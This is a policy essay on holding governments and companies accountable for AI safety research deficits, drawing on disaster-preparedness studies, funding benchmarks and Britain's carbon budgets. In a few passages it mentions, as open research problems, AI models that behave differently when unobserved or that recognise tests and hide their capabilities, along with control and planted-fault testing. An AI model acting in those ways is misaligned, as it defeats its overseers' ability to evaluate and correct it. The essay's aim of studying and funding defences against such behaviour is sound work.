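# Holding institutions accountable for AI safety research deficits that take years to show

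## When the harm arrives after the decision-makers have left

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and free of severe harm, rather than more capable. A typical example is a test of whether a model behaves differently when its input gives no sign that anyone is checking. Foundational safety research has no immediate product use. It includes the theory of learning and agency, and basic work on how neural networks (the layered mathematical functions inside modern AI systems) represent information. One such project tries to work out, from the numbers inside a network, whether it encodes a fact that its answers contradict. A company can run the behaviour test before its next release, but nobody can tell in advance which product will need the foundational work, or when.

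Several kinds of institution decide how much AI safety research happens. Legislatures set public research budgets, often one year at a time, and ministries divide the money among departments and agencies. Research agencies, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States, choose the programmes and projects. At AI companies, executives and boards divide staff time and computing power between safety and new capabilities. Charitable foundations fund some of the work at universities and non-profits. None of these institutions is responsible for the total, so each can cut its own share and blame the others for the shortfall.

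A research deficit is the gap between the amount of safety research done and a stated benchmark, so its size depends on the benchmark chosen. The people who cause a deficit may have left long before it starts to do harm.

### How the lag breaks accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. A minister who must answer questions in parliament and can lose office over the answers is accountable in this sense, but a retired minister who gives an interview about the same decision is not.

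The lag is the time between a funding decision and the harm it causes or fails to prevent. Suppose that in year 0 a minister cancels a programme on detecting hidden faults in AI systems, and the saving shows up in that year's budget. The minister leaves in year 2. In year 8 engineers need but lack a detection method that the programme would probably have produced, and an inquiry reports in year 12.

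Each part of the definition has failed by then. The minister no longer has any duty to explain, and the officials who wrote the advice have moved on. Voters could have judged the decision at an election in year 4, but nothing had gone wrong yet. The inquiry can judge it, but the minister no longer holds a post to be removed from. Several successors could have restarted the programme in the meantime, but each can truthfully say that someone else cancelled it. Judging the minister fairly is also hard, because the inquiry knows in year 12 what engineers turned out to need, which the minister did not know in year 0. Unless someone recorded at the time what the minister had been told, the inquiry cannot tell negligence from bad luck.

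Real cases can run much longer. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and flood defences, planning to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008. When Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005, the work was unfinished and the president was the eighth to hold office since it began. The lag for AI may be so much shorter that some of the people responsible are still in their jobs when the harm arrives.

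A long lag leaves room for political short-termism, the tendency of governments to favour benefits that come soon over larger ones that come later. Political scientists have mostly used natural disasters to study how strong this tendency is and whether voters are to blame for it.

### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for paying out after them. For each US county, they matched the incumbent party's vote share in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal records of disaster spending and a database of damage to property and crops. They counted spending after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, as relief, and spending beforehand, such as flood control, firefighter training and earthquake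 planning, as preparedness. They allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county's permanent party leanings could not produce the result.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

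Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness by relating the damage in a county to preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% rise in that spending, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage, about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within one four-year cycle. The protection lasts longer than one cycle, but it weakens over time, and later savings count for less. With 4% annual interest and a 6% annual loss of protection, the savings over all later cycles come to $7.37 divided by 0.48, or about $15.

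That figure is uncertain because the 0.105% estimate has a wide margin of error, and carrying that margin through the same arithmetic gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project in line is expected to return somewhat less. Even a $3 return would make preparedness worth the money.

Healy and Malhotra found little support for versions of the idea that voters ignore preparedness because its benefits come after the president who paid for it has left. About 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters did not reward those either. Spending in the year before an election did not win noticeably more votes than spending earlier in the term. Direct payment did matter, since relief paid to individuals won votes and relief spent on collective goods,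 such as clearing debris, did not.

Speeding up projects would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. A flood defence can be finished within one term, but the flood it guards against may still be years away, and when the flood comes voters see only the damage that happened. A safety research programme that reports within three years would be in the same position.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and did not ask voters what they wanted. In their 2021 national survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said government should put prevention ahead of relief and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government agreed. The preference held up against counterarguments, and a follow-up survey in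 2023 again found strong support. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

Survey respondents could support prevention without paying for it, although the survey did warn that more spending might mean higher taxes. The larger difference from an election is that the survey told people about prevention spending, and an ordinary voter may never hear of it. Gilens and colleagues think this could explain the flat election results. They cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Officials who believe this have little reason to publicize prevention projects such as levees.

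There is weak evidence from one American programme that publicity helps. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and drew in local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democratic vote held up 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the regions the scheme had helped to prepare.

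### How careful voters can still get too little prevention

Both of these accounts leave open the possibility that better-informed voters would solve the problem. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which they do not. Its voters reason perfectly and know that the government spends too little on prevention, but they re-elect it at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

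In this argument, voters cannot tell whether a politician wants to protect the public or steer contracts to friends. Prevention money is easy to misuse because nobody can check a sea wall until the storm arrives. A big prevention budget may come from an honest politician facing a real danger or from a dishonest one with friends in construction. If dishonest politicians have more to gain from big budgets, cautious voters will treat a big budget as a bad sign. An honest politician who wants to stay in office then spends less than the danger calls for, and a dishonest one who wants to stay does the same. Voters see modest budgets from everybody, so they have no reason to throw anyone out, and they would gain nothing by doing so because the replacement would face the same suspicion.

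A model of this kind shows that the outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Its central assumption has some experimental support. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), the political scientist Talbot Andrews and collaborators had people play a game for real money in which a group had to pay to avert a simulated disaster. One player, the leader, knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When the leader could profit from overpayment, the others trusted the leader less and paid in less. However, respondents to the survey by Gilens and colleagues did not find the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief to prevention. Suspicion probably accounts for part of the shortfall in prevention, but less than the model alone would suggest.

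The model fits research budgets uncomfortably well, because most voters and legislators cannot tell a promising grant in learning theory from a favour to a well-connected laboratory. In *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews told UConn Today that one remedy is to commit the money to a stated plan before asking for it. Andrews gave the cautionary example of a small-town mayor in Oklahoma who asked for disaster prevention funds with few details and was able to divert four million dollars.

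### Where short-termism comes from

Voters are only one possible source of the problem. The political theorist Michael MacKenzie, in *Institutional Design and Sources of Short-Termism* (2016), distinguishes four:

- Voters may be short-sighted, giving distant benefits little weight.
- Politicians face elections every few years and gain most from results that arrive before the next one.
- Powerful interest groups with short-term aims press governments to serve those aims.
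- Future people cannot vote, lobby or complain, because they do not exist yet.

The last of these has its own literature. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, traces the complaint to the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who wrote in 1983 that representatives naturally attend to the people who can vote them in or out. The complaint applies only in part to AI safety research, because if the lag is eight years, most of the people who will suffer are alive now and many already vote. The other three sources matter more here, and the interest groups include AI companies, which bear the cost of any duty to do more safety research.

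In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs asked when governments accept costs now for benefits much later. Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, where some governments had done so, and identified three conditions. Politicians need enough electoral safety to survive the short-term cost, an expectation that the investment will pay off for society, and the institutional capacity to enact it despite opposition from the groups that would bear the cost.

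The electoral condition looks the easiest to meet for safety research, since a research programme costs far less than a pension reform and few voters would notice the expense. Expected payoff is the hard one, especially for foundational research, where even specialists disagree about which lines of work will matter. A minister who sincerely doubts the payoff would make the same cut as one who is thinking only of the short term, so the decision is harder to condemn later.

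### Why a research deficit is a harder case than a neglected levee

Engineers can inspect a neglected levee, and after a flood they can show where it broke. A research deficit leaves nothing to inspect, because the missing method was never developed. To blame the minister who cancelled a research programme years earlier, an inquiry would have to show that the programme would have succeeded in time. Research fails often enough that the minister can always argue that this programme might have failed too.

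People who live on a flood plain know they are at risk and can organise, but nobody knows in advance whom an AI failure will hurt, so no group of future victims forms to lobby for safety research. When a programme closes, only the researchers lose something visible, and legislators can easily dismiss their protests as self-interest.

Success in safety research is also hard to see, because it means that accidents don't happen. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that when people understand a risk poorly, a run of good experience can rationally lead them to underestimate it and take too little care. Each year without a serious AI accident would then weaken the case for the research that may have helped prevent one. Public health has the same difficulty. *Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment* describes preventive care as a "quiet" policy, whose benefits are diffuse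 and distant and which lacks strong backing from interest groups or the public. Safety research closely fits that description. The paper predicts that governments will be especially likely to cut preventive health spending when they reduce budgets, and that a change of governing party will make little difference, since no party wins votes with it.

Healy and Malhotra could put a value on preparedness because storms and floods repeatedly strike thousands of counties, some better prepared than others. There is no comparable record of severe AI failures, so nobody can yet calculate what a dollar of safety research saves. A finance ministry weighing that research against a road or a hospital therefore has no equivalent of the $15 figure.

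A disaster large enough to draw public attention brings money, though not always for the right thing. Healy and Malhotra note the heavy spending on airline security after the attacks of September 2001, which passengers could see, and suggest that it may have been excessive. A visible AI disaster could likewise lead to more checks on products while leaving foundational research unchanged. Public attention also fades quickly. In late 2006, a little over a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their main concern. The inquiry in the invented case reports four years after the harm, when public attention may already have faded.

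## Measuring the research deficit

Holding institutions accountable for a research deficit requires measuring it, but both the benchmark and the amount of research done are in dispute. Analysts disagree about which work counts as safety research, and AI companies publish little about what they spend on it. Benchmarks differ even more. Depending on which is used, Britain's deficit could be anything from zero to tens of billions of pounds a year.

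### What governments and foundations spend

Nobody publishes an official total for world spending on reducing AI risk. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it was between $10 million and $50 million in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In October 2026 the British government promised more than that in a single announcement, with an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

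American figures are larger but less informative. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The government had committed $7.2 billion under matching contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026, and the Defense Department held 98.9% of those contracts' potential value. Because the contracts cover AI products and services of every kind, the figures don't show how much the government spends on safety research or on AI research as a whole.

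Philanthropic funding for reducing AI risk has grown quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, reported on its website at the end of 2025 that it had directed $89 million to this work. By June 2026 the figure was $266 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a larger funder, so foundations and private donors are giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Adding such figures together overstates the total, because the same dollar can appear more than once. The research institute FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient Giving and several other funders had committed that sum during 2025. Adding FAR.AI's income to its funders' grants would count the money twice. Donors' totals for "AI risk" also include policy work, training and conferences. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put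 the field at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff, so nearly half of the field's staff do something other than technical research.

### What companies leave out

The leading AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of how a company divides its computing power, and assumes that 5% goes to safety, 50% to research on new capabilities and 45% to customers. It also cites one company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure covers safety and capability research together.

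Some companies may not have a separate number for safety research to disclose. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company would also have to decide what to count as safety research, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

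Counting published papers is a rough substitute for measuring spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers, or 20%, and 438 of the universities' 3,140, or 14%. However, companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, so safety could make up 20% of a company's papers but a much smaller share of its spending.

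### Safety's share of published papers

Paper counts also depend heavily on where one looks. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS not yet counted.

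*Whose Safety?* (2026) found nearly the same share for 2025, 6.4%, across a larger set of conferences. *Brainrot* (2026) estimated the share for that year at about 12%, or more than 2,000 papers, across a set that included the main language processing conferences. Its classification was evidently more inclusive, though the extra conferences may explain part of the difference.

Safety's share of AI research is much lower outside the leading conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a model to find safety articles across the whole English-language research literature. Even with a deliberately broad definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety made up only about 2% of AI research up to 2023. ETO's newer data imply a share of a little under 3% from 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 American safety articles for that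 period and gives them 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* implies roughly 2 million AI articles over the same period.

These counts therefore run from 2% to 12%. The conference counts agree that the share is growing.

### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known benchmark is one-third of AI research budgets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least that share on a list of safety problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list includes overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers, understanding how models reach decisions, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defending against AI-enabled biological attacks and cyberattacks.

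Bengio and colleagues justify the one-third figure by the size of the stakes and the low share of research then going to safety, which they put at 1–3% of AI publications. They give no calculation for it. They call one-third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which is true only if another third goes to neither safety nor capabilities.

A target set as a share is easy to check and hard to misunderstand, and the amount it requires rises automatically as AI budgets grow. But a government can close its deficit by cutting capability research, without funding any more safety projects, and a country with no AI research has no deficit. The term "ethical use" also makes the deficit harder to measure. *Whose Safety?* counted AI ethics separately and found 1,213 papers in 2025, almost as many as the 1,282 on safety. Including ethics would roughly double the measured share, to about 12%, which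 is still far below a third.

For companies, the deficit could be measured in computing power instead of money. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use a set percentage of their computing power for safety research. Outsiders can detect and measure computing power more easily than they can audit a research budget, but Gan points out that they would still struggle to tell whether a given computation served safety or capabilities.

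### What a cost-benefit calculation would justify

A finance ministry would more naturally ask what reducing the risk is worth. The economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to answer that for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000.

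Jones's model has a single representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. It needs five inputs:

- δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, set at 1%.
- φ is the part of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, set at one half.
- ξ measures how effective spending is. It is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, also set at one half.
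- T is the number of years before the risk arrives, set at 10.
- V is the value of the life that remains, in years of consumption. The $10 million figure gives 180, which falls to about 120 after allowing for the ten years that will have passed and for discounting at 1% a year.

If s is the share of GDP to spend each year, a simplified version of the answer is:

s ≈ φδV − 1/(ξT)

The first term is what people would pay to remove the whole removable risk. With these inputs it is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's income. The second term allows for the limited effect of spending, and equals 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2. Subtracting gives 40% of GDP, but the simplification works only when spending is small. The exact condition is:

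e^(as) = aφδV(1 − s)², where a = −T ln(1 − ξ) ≈ 6.9

The left side grows with spending because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side shrinks because people who have already given up a lot of consumption value each remaining dollar more. Both sides equal about 3 at Jones's main estimate of s, 15.8%.

The best amount of spending depends heavily on the inputs. Halving either the risk, to 0.5%, or the value of a life lowers it to 8.3% of GDP. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little about it, and at least 1% in 65.1%. It fell in between in fewer than 2% of the runs, so a small programme is almost never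 best in this model.

Jones puts no value on future generations in these runs. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to people not yet born. That makes the argument easier for a finance ministry to accept.

The model's weak point is ξ, because there is no record of AI failures to estimate it from. Jones had to choose a range, and the 8.1% average depends on that range. The model also covers every way of reducing the risk, not just research. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's estimate that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Divided among the field's roughly 600 technical staff, that would be over $500 million each. No research field could absorb that much in a year, so the figure is best read as what safety would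 be worth if money could buy it.

### A list of unsolved problems

A benchmark can also be a list of unsolved research problems. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025 and drew up such a list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It is based partly on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI risks. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society.

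The update groups the research into 13 topics in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse. One urgent problem is how to test a model that can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. Another is how to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. Researchers also still need ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, so that users cannot easily train it back in.

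Under this benchmark, the deficit is the set of problems that nobody is working on adequately. That is closer to what people want from research than any sum of money is. The benchmark can also distinguish a lack of research from a lack of action. For example, the 2026 update describes the science of keeping sexual abuse material out of AI systems as comparatively mature, with standards and adoption as the main obstacles, so more research would do little there.

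However, the list is incomplete as a tool for accountability because it includes no costs, deadlines or criteria for deciding when a topic has been solved. Some of its authors also work in the organisations that would receive the money, so a sceptical legislator could easily object to it.

### Britain under all three benchmarks

We can roughly calculate Britain's deficit from the October 2026 announcement if we assume that the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute is the country's only spending on safety research, and that the institute spends it in a single year. The first assumption makes the deficit look larger because it leaves out the institute's existing budget, university grants and research by companies, while the second makes it look smaller.

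The one-third benchmark should be measured against Britain's whole public budget for AI research. The package of about £600 million reported in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) can stand in for that budget, although it includes things that are not research. A third of the package is £200 million, so the deficit is £80 million. But the Treasury listed the institute under the heading "AI Security" with a biosecurity initiative and two cyber-defence schemes, and the four items total £415 million. If all four count as safety, safety has 69% of the package and there is no deficit.

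The cost-benefit benchmark is the 1% of GDP that Jones treats as a cautious minimum. Britain's GDP is roughly £3 trillion, so that comes to £30 billion a year and leaves a deficit of about £29.9 billion. However, Jones's inputs are American, and Britain's economy is about an eighth as large, so the same share of income would buy an eighth as much research. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero whenever ξT × φδV is less than 1. This product is 5 × 0.6 = 3 with the American inputs, but about 0.4 for Britain paying alone. Britain would therefore be right to spend nothing if it paid alone and counted only British lives, but it might owe tens of billions if its partners had agreed to spend the same share.

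If each of the 13 topics in the 2026 Singapore Consensus needs one research group, and each group costs $30 million, the amount FAR.AI raised while planning to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, the total cost is $390 million, or about £290 million. That is about £170 million more than Britain has paid. If Britain instead covered 4% of the cost, matching its share of the world's safety articles in ETO's data, it would owe about £12 million, and it has already paid about ten times that amount.

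| Benchmark | Assumption | Research required | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the package | Only the institute counts | £200m | £80m |
| One-third of the package | Everything under "AI Security" counts | £200m | None |
| Cost-benefit | 1% of GDP | £30bn a year | £29.9bn |
| Cost-benefit | Britain pays alone | £0 | None |
| List of problems | One group for each topic | £290m | £170m |
| List of problems | Britain pays 4% of the cost | £12m | None |

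The largest deficit is more than 370 times the smallest one above zero. Each benchmark also shows no deficit if one assumption is changed in a way that a reasonable official could defend. A government that may choose its assumptions after seeing the spending figures can therefore always report no deficit. The definition of safety research, the denominator and the country's share have to be set before the government sees those figures.

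### Relabelling other work as safety

In the British example, the deficit is either £80 million or zero, depending entirely on whether the planned AI Biosecurity Lab counts as AI safety research. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, which may be an excellent use of public money but does not make any AI system more reliable or controllable. A minister could still defend counting it, because Bengio and colleagues include defences against AI-enabled biological attacks in their list of research problems.

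Paper counts can also include work that has little to do with safety. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) included explainability, fairness, privacy and ethics. The most common journal in its technical results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems", which suggests that it counted a good deal of ordinary machine learning. Newer counts use software to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. If grants depended on the count, researchers would have a strong reason to put the word "safety" in their abstracts, and the software would have trouble identifying papers that had only added the word.

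Counting by label can also miss safety work. The British institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a search for "safety" in department names would have found less after the change even if the staff had kept doing the same research. Publishing the classification of every item partly protects against this. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does so, and anyone who disagrees about a paper can look up why the classifier included it.

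### Counting money when results matter

Even an honestly reported total can hide important gaps. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, 1,114 were about interpretability (how models work inside) or alignment training (teaching them to behave as intended). Only nine were about control (limiting the harm a model can do even if its training has failed), although the 2026 Singapore Consensus devotes one of its four chapters to it. Control researchers often publish outside conferences, so this count understates their work. But a country could reach any spending target by funding more of what its researchers already do, while still doing almost no work on control.

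More money can also buy the same research at a higher price. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and if several funders raise their budgets at once, some of the increase will go to higher salaries. Spending would then rise faster than the number of people doing the work.

Results are harder to count. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, but citations measure attention from other researchers. FAR.AI aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, and it is not obvious who would decide whether a paper qualified. The most useful measure for accountability might be a short list of problems with a test for each, written before the money is spent. For example, one test could be whether independent testers can still find a hidden fault in a model that knows it is being tested. Tests exist for some problems, such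 as resistance to known attacks, but probably not yet for most foundational research.

### A readiness score that misled

Governments already use scores to judge how prepared they are for rare disasters, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested one of these scores within months of its publication. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, using public documents to answer 140 questions about each country. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

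Covid-19 began spreading within months. Jones cites a toll of 1.3 million deaths in the United States, out of just over 7 million recorded worldwide. The country has about 4% of the world's people but had about 18% of the recorded deaths. Britain also had one of the higher death rates in western Europe during the first year. New Zealand, which the index had placed 35th, had one of the lowest death rates in the rich world.

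The index mostly measured whether a country had laboratories, plans, laws and trained staff. It could not measure whether political leaders would act early or whether people would follow their advice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the index, because countries that test more record more deaths, and rich countries have older populations. A 2023 analysis in *BMJ Global Health*, by a team that included some of the index's creators, adjusted for both and found that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. But the index was still badly wrong about the country it ranked highest.

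The 2019 Global Health Security Index warned that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the United States ranked 175th on access to healthcare. The United States' first-place overall ranking attracted more attention than those details, and a politician asked about pandemic planning could quote the ranking alone.

A similar index for AI safety would probably count institutes, published strategies and testing agreements, and Britain and the United States would probably lead again. ETO already ranks the United States first for safety articles, but it describes safety as a small part of AI research there too. A country can lead the others and still have a large deficit, so its distance from a fixed benchmark is a better measure than its rank. Testing matters more than either measure. Before Covid-19, an unannounced exercise might have revealed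 slow decisions that no questionnaire could. The equivalent for AI would be to give an institute a model with a planted fault and see whether its methods detect it.

### Why late money may not repair a deficit

A research deficit needs measuring every year because the lag before it shows can do damage that a government can't undo by following ten lean years with one generous one. This is partly because people take time to train. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, and a new graduate is not yet ready to lead a group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. At that pace, the field would take nine years to grow eightfold. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff in a single year, but one institute can do that by hiring people trained elsewhere, which is not an option for the field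 as a whole.

Some of the work also has to happen in order. Bengio and colleagues want powerful AI systems to help defend against misuse, but they note that researchers must first learn how to make those systems safe. Doubling the budget for defenses would not speed up that earlier research. Bengio and colleagues also say that training bigger models will not be enough to solve these problems, and that some may need breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict.

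Economic models also support starting safety research early. In Jones's model, spending accumulates until the risk arrives. With 20 years to prepare, the best level of spending is 10.2% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.62%. With only five years, it is 16.9% a year, and the remaining risk is still higher, at 0.78%. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and lowers every later danger, so knowledge gained earlier reduces more of them. Gan concludes that safety research should get its largest share of computing power, relative to customers, near the start.

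One argument for waiting is that researchers who start later can study the systems that exist, while early researchers may have spent years on designs that nobody built. Gan's conclusion would also weaken if safety research became much more productive over time, as it might if AI systems took over much of the work. A funder who delays for that reason is making a forecast, and accountability would require the funder to write it down at the time, with a date by which productivity should have risen.

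## Writing a target into law and reporting against it

A statutory target is a level or date written into law that a government must meet or explain missing. For safety research, its main attraction is that ministers can be held to account sooner. Cutting a research programme may cause harm that nobody notices for eight years, but a minister who spends less than the law requires will have missed the target by the end of the financial year, and the shortfall will appear in the accounts.

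Britain has had statutory targets for greenhouse gas emissions since 2008, and emissions have stayed within their legal limits so far. It has also had a statutory target for overseas aid since 2015, but ministers dropped it when money was short. In 2005 the US Congress gave NASA a deadline for finding dangerous asteroids, and NASA missed it by a wide margin.

### Britain's carbon budgets

Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the minister responsible for climate policy must ensure that Britain's net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. The original figure was 80%, which Parliament raised in 2019. A single target in 2050 would let one government after another postpone the work, so the minister must also set a limit on total emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period from 2008 onwards. The deadline for setting each budget is 30 June in the twelfth year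 before the period begins. The seventh budget has followed this path:

- In February 2025 the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts that the Act created, published its advice on the level.
- On 2 June 2026 Miliband (2026), as energy secretary, proposed a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990. This followed the committee's advice.
- On 24 June 2026 the House of Commons approved the limit by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).
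- By 31 May 2044 whoever is then the minister must tell Parliament whether Britain kept to it.

By 30 June each year, the committee reports to Parliament on whether the government is likely to meet its targets, and the government must respond to the committee's points by 15 October. Ministers fund the committee and can direct how it works, but the *Climate Change Act 2008* bars them from directing the content of its advice. A minister who sets a carbon budget that differs from the committee's recommendation must publish the reasons.

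A government that exceeds a carbon budget must explain why and propose ways to make up the excess in later periods, but it pays no fine. It can borrow up to 1% of the next period's budget and carry unused allowance forward. Changing a budget after the deadline for setting it requires a significant change in circumstances and a vote in Parliament, and nobody can change it after the period has ended. These limits on changes prevent a government from choosing its benchmark after seeing the result.

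Britain met the first three budgets, which ran to 2022, and emissions in 2025 were 50% below their 1990 level. It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused. The financial crisis reduced emissions during the first budget period, and almost half of the fall since 2008 came from electricity supply, where wind and solar power became much cheaper.

The final statement comes far too late to hold anyone responsible. The coalition government set the fourth budget in 2011 and left office in 2015, but the official *Carbon budgets* page gives 31 May 2029 as the deadline for reporting on that budget. If accountability under the Act depended on the final statement, it would fail in the same way as an inquiry in year 12.

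### How two ministers' plans failed in court

The Act also creates duties that a minister can break immediately. The minister must prepare policies that he or she considers will meet the budgets already set, and report them to Parliament. The government published its Net Zero Strategy in October 2021 to fulfil these duties, and Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged it in the High Court.

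Officials had calculated that the strategy's measurable policies would deliver 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. They had also calculated each policy's contribution, but their briefing gave the minister only the total and did not identify the policies that would fill the remaining 5%. The judge, Holgate (2022), ruled in *FoE v BEIS summary* that the minister could not weigh the risk of missing the target without this information. The report to Parliament was also unlawful because it left out the individual contributions and the 5% gap. Holgate rejected the argument that the policies' calculated cuts had to add up to 100%, and ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

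Grant Shapps became the responsible minister in October 2022. In November officials warned him that the measurable cuts could slip to about 85% of the amount needed. By March 2023 their figure was 97%, but it assumed that every policy would deliver in full. Officials advised that this assumption was reasonable, although a chart they had shown him in November rated only just over half of the necessary cuts at medium confidence or better. Shapps approved the plan. In the second case, *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security*, the government's barrister accepted that some policies would fall short. The judge, Sheldon (2024), ruled that the decision was irrational because the evidence did not support the assumption.

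The first ruling came nine months after the strategy and the second 13 months after the plan, so the courts were judging recent decisions about emissions in the 2030s. They could do this because they had the briefing papers, which recorded what the minister knew at the time.

Neither ruling affected the career of the minister who made the decision. Five people held the climate brief between October 2021 and July 2024, and Shapps was defence secretary by the time of the second judgment. The court ordered his successor, Claire Coutinho, to produce a new report within 12 months, according to *Friends of the Earth wins High Court fight* (2024) by Leigh Day, the campaigners' solicitors. A Labour government published the replacement in October 2025, after an extension. The courts also judged only the ministers' reasoning, so a minister with an accurate briefing could have lawfully approved a fairly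 weak plan.

### What the Climate Change Committee adds

The committee's influence on debate is easier to document than its influence on emissions. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. Politicians from all the major parties used its analysis, increasingly over time. Most supported the committee and cited its work to hold the government to account or argue for more ambitious policies. There was little sign that ministers used it merely to justify decisions they had already made. The paper describes the committee's main role as that of a "knowledge broker", a trusted supplier of information.

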